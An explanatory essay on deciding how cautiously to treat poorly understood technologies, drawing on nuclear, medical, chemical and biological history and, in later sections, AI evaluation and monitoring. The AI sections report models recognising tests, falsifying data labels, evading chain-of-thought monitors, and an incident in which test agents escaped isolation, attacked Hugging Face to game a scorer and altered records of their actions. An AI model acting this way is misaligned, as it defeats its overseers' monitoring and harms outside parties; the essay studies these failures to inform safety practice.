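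Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it produced it at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, falling below a factor of three at around 100 billion degrees. But Wiescher and Langanke say that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. The report estimated that a bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres to reach the dangerous range. Even then, the electrons would lose more energy by colliding with light, and the reaction would stop.

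The physicists didn't need a complete theory of nitrogen fusion for the calculation. They knew which quantities determined the outcome, and they could assume a pessimistic value for the one they hadn't measured. Partial understanding can therefore be enough to end an alarm if it covers the worst case.

The three were not certain, however, and called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The worry came back as bombs grew and testing moved underwater, where there is more hydrogen. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to measure the reactions, and its physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen,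 as the oceans contain. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, released about 50 megatons.

Many people know this story through a different number, about three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the earth had been higher than that, but it was slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in 1975 to warn of an "ultimate catastrophe". Bethe replied that the chance had never been three in a million, because ignition was "simply impossible".

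Bethe was right about the air, but in 1942 nobody could be sure yet. The number in Buck's story seems to be a remembered threshold that readers mistook for a measurement. The calculation by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller was more useful because critics could check whether each assumption really was the worst case.

### When the argument may be wrong

Los Alamos physicists made a serious mistake with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested on 1 March 1954. They expected it to release between 4 and 8 megatons, but it released 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied a large part of the energy.

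Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to make a general point about safety calculations. If an expert calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, that is the chance *if the argument is sound*. To find the chance overall, one has to include the possibility that it isn't. Let $f$ be the chance of a serious flaw, $r_{\text{sound}}$ the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ the chance if it is flawed. The overall chance $r$ is then

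$$r = (1 - f)\,r_{\text{sound}} + f\,r_{\text{flawed}}$$

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Then

$$r \approx 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The chance is now about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. For a disaster that would kill all of the roughly 6.5 billion people then alive, this raises the expected number of deaths from about 6.5 to 6,500. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the expert made a mistake.

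The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get a drug dose wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

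The safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, considered fears that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. From this they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year. But the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

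The argument did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. The earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that survived, even if most planets didn't. After correcting for this, they still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year. By then the accelerator had been running for five years based on the flawed argument.

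When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, nearly every way of being wrong makes the true figure larger, so uncertainty is more likely to raise the risk than lower it. Correcting for possible error hardly matters for ordinary risks, since it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. It also matters little when the stakes are small, as an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire wouldn't change anyone's plans.

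Ord and colleagues recommend separate arguments that don't share the same weak points. A later review of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva did this for the fear that it might produce black holes, with each argument covering part of the risk left by the one before. The review first argued that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would very probably keep an electric charge, in which case black holes made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If they didn't keep a charge either, any that could eat the earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

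Even so, the most extreme figures are hard to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the two physicists behind that review, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at an Oxford conference. No chain of human reasoning is that reliable. The figure might be right if the physics is right, but the chance of a mistake in the physics is far larger than $10^{-40}$.

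The weak point in this method is $r_{\text{flawed}}$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for a collider. A flawed proof of safety leaves people where they were before they heard it and gives them no evidence of danger, so how much they should worry depends on whether they already had a reason to.

### Harm that stays with the user

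Scherer compares opaque AI with medicine, but a commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* objects that a drug harms only the people who take it.

Two ways of preventing smallpox show why the severity of failure matters. Before the 1790s, doctors deliberately infected healthy people with a little material from a smallpox patient's sores. This usually caused a mild illness and then protected them for life, but it was real smallpox, and they could pass it on to neighbours who hadn't agreed to the risk. Edward Jenner's vaccine used cowpox instead, which is much milder and rarely spreads from person to person. Nobody could explain either method. As Scherer notes, the leading theory at the time was that bad-smelling fumes caused such diseases, and viruses were unknown for another century. The methods deserved different treatment because the older one could do more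 harm, even though both were poorly understood. Britain banned the older one in 1840 and kept the vaccine.

The smallpox case also shows that medicine can harm people other than the patient. Antibiotics can do this today, because overusing them helps resistant bacteria spread, and these bacteria can kill people who have never taken the drug. So the commenter's contrast is too simple, though it fairly describes aspirin or lithium.

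Understanding a thing doesn't keep it contained either. Another commenter in the same discussion said that people understand computer viruses but not biological weapons. A programmer can know every line of a virus and still be unable to call it back once it has reached other people's machines. Scherer's own example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. He had seen no suggestion that the designers of the trading programs involved didn't understand them. The trouble came from the programs interacting in ways nobody could predict. The harm spread to investors who had never used such a program, but it wasn't ruinous, because prices largely recovered the same afternoon.

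It helps, then, to ask who would be harmed if an AI system failed, whether the harm could spread, and whether anyone could withdraw the system afterwards. If a program that reads X-rays in one hospital fails, it harms that hospital's patients, and the hospital can switch it off. If ten thousand hospitals use the same program, its mistakes reach far more people, but each hospital can still stop using it. An agent that can send messages, run code and copy files to other computers could do harm in places its owner doesn't know about. If it also acted to prevent people from switching it off, the comparison with aspirin would no longer hold at all.

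The commenter claimed only that an AI smarter than people would not *necessarily* be confined. That is enough to show that good experience with unexplained drugs is no reassurance about such an AI. It doesn't show that such an AI would cause a catastrophe, or that anyone has built one. Comparing such an AI to the human brain, which nobody fully understands either, isn't reassuring. A third commenter replied that people know human preferences are mostly not too strange, and that no human has superhuman abilities. People know both from long experience with other people, and nobody has such experience with a new kind of mind.

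### What makes a catastrophe credible

If imagining a catastrophe were enough to stop a project, anybody could stop any project by describing a bad enough result. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over money by promising an enormous reward. The victim doesn't believe him, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

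The philosopher Huw Price, who used to work at a Cambridge centre on existential risk, defends a principle that seems open to this abuse. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He criticised a *Nature* editorial for dismissing talk of AI doomsday as "fearmongering". He thinks anyone who wants to set such a danger aside bears the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly ignoring it would do much more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

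His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against launching, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it nearer one in 100. The shuttle's 24 earlier flights couldn't settle the argument, because the rule of three gave an upper bound on the risk of about 12 per cent, above both estimates. The engineers who had warned against launching deserved a hearing because they could say which part would fail and why the cold made failure more likely.

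Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection, and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He doesn't think the objection applies to AI, because leading AI scientists have given probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. Their expertise is a good reason not to dismiss these estimates, but the estimates are still judgements, and Price says there are major figures on both sides. An expert's estimate deserves more weight when it comes with reasons that other people can examine.

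Ord and colleagues answer a milder version of the objection, that their method would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way it could. As far as anyone can tell, the world is just as likely to end if the pencil isn't dropped, so the two risks cancel out. A catastrophe counts only if there is some reason to think the action makes it more likely.

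It is reasonable to call a catastrophe credible if someone can describe the steps that would lead to it, those steps are consistent with what people already know, and knowledgeable critics have tried and failed to refute them. It becomes more credible when some of the steps have already happened on a smaller scale. Nobody should have to produce an example of the whole disaster because, as Taleb and colleagues point out, evidence of ruin arrives too late to be useful.

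Teller's fear passed the first part of this test because nitrogen nuclei do release energy when they fuse, and the bomb would be hotter than anything people had made before. It failed when the physicists compared the energy gained with the energy lost. A claim that the bomb would wake a sleeping dragon would have failed the first part, and nobody would have needed a calculation to reject it.

People should also require more evidence for responses that demand greater sacrifices. Price's low bar is for taking a danger seriously. Teller's question easily justified having a few physicists spend some weeks on a calculation. Abandoning the bomb during a war, when Germany might have been building one, would have needed a stronger case.

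AI researchers have nothing like the nitrogen calculation. They can't name a quantity that would have to pass a certain limit for an AI to escape human control, so they can't show that it stays safely below that limit. But they can break a proposed disaster into steps. If someone claims that a program that only sorts photographs will destroy humanity, most of the steps are missing. If the claim is about an agent that copies itself to other computers, pays for its own computing power and resists being switched off, testers can test separately whether a given model can do each of these things and whether it ever tries.

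## Check whether failure would be noticed and stopped in time

A failure does less damage if people notice it early and can stop it. The harm takes some time $d$ to show, somebody needs a further time $t$ to trace it to the tool, and withdrawing the tool takes a time $w$. If $u$ people start using the tool each month, the number exposed over the whole period is about

$$u\,(d + t + w)$$

People can often estimate these delays without knowing how the tool works. Knowing how it works helps most when $d$ is long, because someone may be able to warn others before any harm is visible.

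### Boilers, thalidomide and chlorofluorocarbons

The water in a steam boiler is well above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. If the metal gives way, much of the water turns to steam at once. Between 1816 and 1848 about 230 boilers exploded on American steamboats, and more than 2,500 people died. It was obvious without a study that these boats had failed and that the boiler was the part responsible.

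People disagreed about why boilers burst. One theory was that water broke down on overheated metal and released hydrogen, which then exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test such theories, and it rejected this one. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests and licensed engineers. Physicists were only just working out thermodynamics, but the inspectors didn't need it. They pumped water into a boiler until the pressure was higher than it would be in use, and checked whether the metal held.

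So the explosions made the harm obvious from the start, but an effective law still took 36 years. Boilers kept exploding after it passed. The steamboat *Sultana* blew up in April 1865, days after a mechanic had hurriedly patched a leaking boiler, and more than 1,100 people died. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58. The state then wrote detailed rules for building boilers, and American engineers drew up a national code a few years later.

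The harm from thalidomide took longer to appear. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in October 1957, and some doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug damages an embryo if the mother takes it between roughly the third and fifth weeks after conception, often before she knows she is pregnant. Nobody could see the damage until the birth, about eight months later. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told the company he suspected the drug, and the company stopped German sales within two weeks. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe malformations, many of them with very short arms or legs. Some were born months after the withdrawal because their mothers had already taken the drug.

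The eight-month delay accounts for only a small part of the four years on sale, most of which passed before anyone traced the cause. Lenz was fortunate that the typical defect was so rare. If a country usually has two such births a year and a drug adds 50, any children's doctor would notice the change. If the drug instead added 50 cases of a defect that already affects 5,000 babies a year, the ordinary variation from year to year, about $\sqrt{5000} \approx 71$, would hide them. Aspirin's link with Reye's syndrome stayed hidden for a similar reason, because the children who took it were already ill.

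This warning also came from observing harm. Researchers didn't identify the protein in the embryo that thalidomide attaches to until 2010. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market without knowing the mechanism or having heard of any malformed babies. She had read reports of nerve damage in adults and asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which it didn't have.

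Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, had one of the best safety records in industry. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed them for refrigerators in 1928, to replace gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs don't burn and hardly react with anything. In June 1974, after more than forty years of use, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out what follows from that. If nothing near the ground breaks the gases down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then reacts with ozone, which shields the earth from most of that light:

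$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single one can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Scientists warned about CFCs because they understood how these chemicals could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss. But in May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. This was far more than the theory had predicted, because chemists had left out reactions on the icy particles of polar clouds. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as possible errors, and the scientists in charge were still checking them when the British report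 appeared.

In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and richer countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. But nobody can retrieve the gas that has already escaped, and one common type stays in the air for about a century. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

| | Steam boilers | Thalidomide | CFCs |
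|---|---|---|---|
| From cause to visible harm | Seconds after the metal fails | About eight months | Decades |
| Tracing the cause | Easy to blame the boiler, harder to say why it burst | Hard until doctors compared rare cases | Needed chemistry and long measurements |
| Withdrawal | One boiler at a time | Sales stopped quickly, but births continued | Production stopped over years, and the gas remains |
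| What raised the warning | Explosions | Malformed babies | Knowledge of the mechanism |

An AI model could belong in any of these columns. If it runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off in minutes. If the developer has published the parameters, other people have copies that the developer has no practical way to recall. The harm may be obvious, such as a deleted mailbox, or hard to trace, such as slightly worse medical advice given to a million people.

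### When the thing tested can respond to the test

Some machines work differently when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the standard emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, some of the cars gave off up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More standard tests would only have produced more passes. Researchers found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

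Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour on purpose, but a language model may acquire something like it without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by having another model read the reasoning the first model writes before it answers, and counting how often that reasoning mentions a test.

Signs that models know they are being tested have become more common in some of the most capable models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the AI deception-testing organisation Apollo Research, reported a rate of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. These figures come from different models, so they don't measure how much training changed any one of them. OpenAI's researchers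 have better evidence on that point. They found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight while being trained to be more capable. The increase appeared in games and ability tests as well as in safety tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the most capable model the company had broadly released by then. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent when it could reason for as long as the settings allowed.

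Such remarks are rare in other models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on 3,000 answers from each of six openly available models to questions that test honesty. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and nearly all of the rest contained only weak or ambiguous hints. The rate clearly depends on the model and the test, so a figure for Astra doesn't apply to AI models in general.

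Apollo's results show why the awareness matters. In one of its simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. This may be a large improvement, but Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that, with so much awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

The rule of three can give a rough idea of what awareness costs. Suppose a model recognises a fraction $a$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests say anything about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, so $n$ clean tests give an upper bound on its failure rate of about

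$$\frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}$$

If the model recognises none of the 3,000 clean tests as tests, the bound is 0.1 per cent. If $a$ is 41 per cent, the bound rises only to 0.17 per cent, which most people could accept. If $a$ is 99 per cent, just 30 tests count and the bound is about 10 per cent. Nobody knows $a$, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It may also recognise mainly the tests that seriously tempt it, which are the ones testers care about most.

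A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently, and researchers disagree about how often it does. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) also cites an experiment on open models in which the same kind of editing had small effects at most.

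A model that suspects it is being tested can even look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated security exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside its task. The model often wrote that the setting might be a simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute hadn't determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the results, and it noted that other companies' models had described real parts of their surroundings as simulated.

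OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and simulated what Astra and Sol would have done next. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning more often than Sol did, in 9.6 per cent of tasks against 2.8, but when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned it, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This is better evidence than a staged temptation because the tasks were real, though Astra may still have suspected a test without saying so.

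Models may already often be aware that they are being tested without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK institute's comparison of two Anthropic models. When the institute asked the models after a test whether they had been in one, Claude Opus 4.6 answered yes in 45.5 per cent of cases and Opus 4.5 in 12.5 per cent. But Opus 4.6 had mentioned this unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, against 11.0 per cent for the older model. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling. The question itself may have prompted some of the yes answers, so each model's true rate could be anywhere between its two figures.

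Donnelly and colleagues tested whether researchers could tell from a model's internal activity that it had recognized a test without saying so. To check the detectors, they needed another way to observe this awareness, so they trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to say nothing about tests in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of detector, including the Jacobian lens, which reads a model's intermediate steps as words. They fitted each one to the model as it was before this training, so that it couldn't simply learn what § meant, and none did consistently better than chance.

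This was meant to be an easy case. The altered model responded mostly to obvious cues. It printed § on 99.7 per cent of one set of multiple-choice exam questions but on only 5 per cent of one set of harmful requests. A detector that can't detect something so obvious is unlikely to find anything subtler. But the training was artificial, and detectors fitted to the original model may have worked badly partly because the training had changed the model's internal activity.

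### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Most of these measurements depend on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. A second model can monitor this text while the first is working and alert a person if it finds, say, a plan to cheat. This works best on problems too hard to solve without writing the steps down, because the steps then have to appear in the text.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that this kind of monitoring had become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks too. But OpenAI noted that the findings were "largely based on adversarial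 evaluations", in which testers instruct the model to evade the monitors.

The system card is somewhat less reassuring than that qualification suggests. In tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything, monitors that read its reasoning also did worse than they had with Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, except in two tests. In one of these, a hint in the question had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the hint. So a monitor can lose information without any attempt to deceive it, because a more capable model can work with fewer written steps.

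OpenAI measured how well the models could control their written reasoning by giving them instructions about it, such as to alternate capital and small letters. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could also leave out whatever a monitor looks for. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal one line of reasoning inside text about something else. It therefore expects evasion to be limited mostly to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning, though there are now many more of those.

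A monitor can also watch what a model does. Monitors given only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but part of the improvement was accidental. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra had hidden them more clumsily.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it broke security and safety rules less often than Sol in other tests. But in one of those tests, the simulation with 54,218 tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less about what it was doing might get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The drop in serious flags is large enough that this probably doesn't explain all of it, but nobody can say how much it explains.

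Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers several times, so a model can do more work between one written word and the next. OpenAI was fairly confident that this design had not caused Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Outside experts worried more that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Several of them did not claim that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the company to lead work on an industry standard.

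### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI was measuring how good several models were at finding security flaws, and it had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in an isolated environment with no internet access, but both restrictions failed.

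In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

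According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a team at the company saw an agent using an earlier message board around 26 May, and also saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to one of the tests, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the internal service that hosted the message board. They took the service offline and made repairs, but the people in charge didn't grasp how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

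Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion itself, partly with its own AI tools, and that an autonomous agent system was responsible. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI got an alert about unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after the first signs. It told the public the next day.

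The investigators concluded that the agents had mostly been trying to cheat on their test. Many had impossible tasks and hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most of those active on the board joined in anyway. A few agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents were trying to defeat a check that the scorer did not make, so the attack gained them nothing.

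OpenAI blamed a tendency to cheat for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's report. They spent six days in all at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July.

This was arguably a failure that people caught and dealt with. Hugging Face stopped the intruders within days, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI shut down the tests, restricted access to the model mainly responsible, let outsiders examine more than a thousand records and later paused some of its training. The harm was limited, and both companies learned from it. The setting was also unusual, since OpenAI later found that its ordinary product safeguards could make such behaviour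 more than 100 times rarer.

The case for calling it late is stronger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The victim noticed the attack before the developer did. The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover its role concerned what the agents were doing in OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face's investigation. Nine days is much shorter than thalidomide's four years, but the attack took three days, so OpenAI learned of it too late to stop it.

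OpenAI says its monitors would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in, but they weren't running on these tests. That is plausible, but the company had since improved the monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the claim doesn't show how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind. The monitors also read the chain of thought, which was remarkably frank in this case. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents altered some of the records of their actions on a small scale. Where they gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning, or that meant to hide from its developers, would have been harder to catch.

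One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can know yet whether it will be. OpenAI has at least changed its rules for responding to alerts. On 27 June its staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

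## Choose a response and say what would change it

OpenAI's staff now know in advance what should make them pause a suspicious activity and what would let it continue. Anyone deciding how to treat a poorly understood tool needs to know the same two things. Otherwise they may keep restricting the tool after the reasons for doing so are gone, or keep allowing it despite evidence that they should stop.

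### Five responses

| Response | When it fits | What it costs | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The record is long and conditions are the same, or failures are cheap and obvious | Occasional small losses | An unexpected kind of failure, or a new use |
| Use with limits and monitoring | The record is decent, harm is bounded, and someone would notice a failure in time | Staff time, false alarms and some useful jobs forbidden | A longer good record loosens the limits, and a serious failure tightens them |
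| Staged release | The record says little about the next use, but harm would show up in a small trial | Most people wait, and the early users bear the risk | A clean stage opens the next one |
| Hold until a stated condition is met | There is a credible route to severe harm, people might not stop it in time, and tests or safeguards could settle the matter | The benefits lost while waiting, and perhaps a lead over rivals | The stated finding or safeguard |
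| Halt with no date | There is a credible route to ruin, and nobody knows a safe way to rule it out | All the benefits, and whatever people would have learned from use | A new way to test the tool, understand it or contain it |

Ordinary use, monitored use and staged release are forms of caution, while a hold or a halt is a form of alarm. The choice is made separately for each use of a tool, so a hospital could let a program write appointment letters but hold off on using it to prescribe.

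Each stage of a staged release has to include enough uses to reveal rare faults. By the rule of three, a company needs about 30,000 uses without a failure to put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 10,000, so a first stage of 500 users would probably miss a fault that rare. Each stage also has to last longer than the harm takes to show. A two-month trial of thalidomide in pregnant women would have missed the birth defects, which were seen only when the babies were born months later.

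A hold is worth its cost only if something useful can happen during it. Suppose there is a chance $p$ that a tool has a dangerous fault, which would do harm $C$ if the tool went into use. Tests during the hold would find the fault with probability $q$. Waiting costs $b$ a month in lost benefits, and the hold lasts $T$ months. Then the hold pays if

$$p\,q\,C > b\,T$$

Suppose a drug would save 100 lives a month but has a 2 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would kill 20,000 people before anyone withdrew it. A three-month test that catches the defect 80 per cent of the time would prevent 320 deaths on average, while the delay would lead to 300, so the test is just worth doing. A twelve-month test that catches it 95 per cent of the time would prevent 380 deaths on average, but the delay would lead to 1,200. If nobody has a test, $q$ is zero and waiting achieves nothing, so the choice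 is between using the drug and giving it up.

Biologists faced that choice over mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that few natural enemies could attack it. Building one to test this would create the danger. They recommended an open-ended halt on making one, to be lifted only if compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

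### Recombinant DNA

Fifty years earlier, biologists had paused some of their work on recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, for a similar reason. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their co-workers found a fairly simple way to make bacteria copy foreign DNA, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

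In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked for the delay to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

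About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Nobody had yet tested the hazards properly, so participants relied on the letter's other condition, a way to stop the spread. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the containment matched the guessed danger. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits.

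The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1, an ordinary room where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed suite for the most dangerous work. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain that couldn't build its cell wall without a chemical scarce in the human gut.

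Several findings supported the NIH's decision to begin relaxing the rules at the end of 1978. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not become an epidemic germ by acquiring a bit of foreign DNA. The strain had lived in laboratories since 1922 and no longer settled in the human gut. In the same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain stretches that a cell has to cut out before it can use the genes. Bacteria can't do this, so they usually can't make a working protein from raw animal DNA. Cohen also reported that bacteria could join pieces of foreign DNA inside their own cells, which suggested that such combinations weren't entirely new to nature.

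In the most direct test, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The cloned DNA was far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments were either exempt from the guidelines or needed only the lowest level of containment.

In the polyoma test, researchers tried what people had feared on animals under strict containment, where a bad result would have harmed only mice. The discoveries about K-12 and animal genes explained why many untried experiments would probably be safe too, a conclusion too general for any number of uneventful experiments to support.

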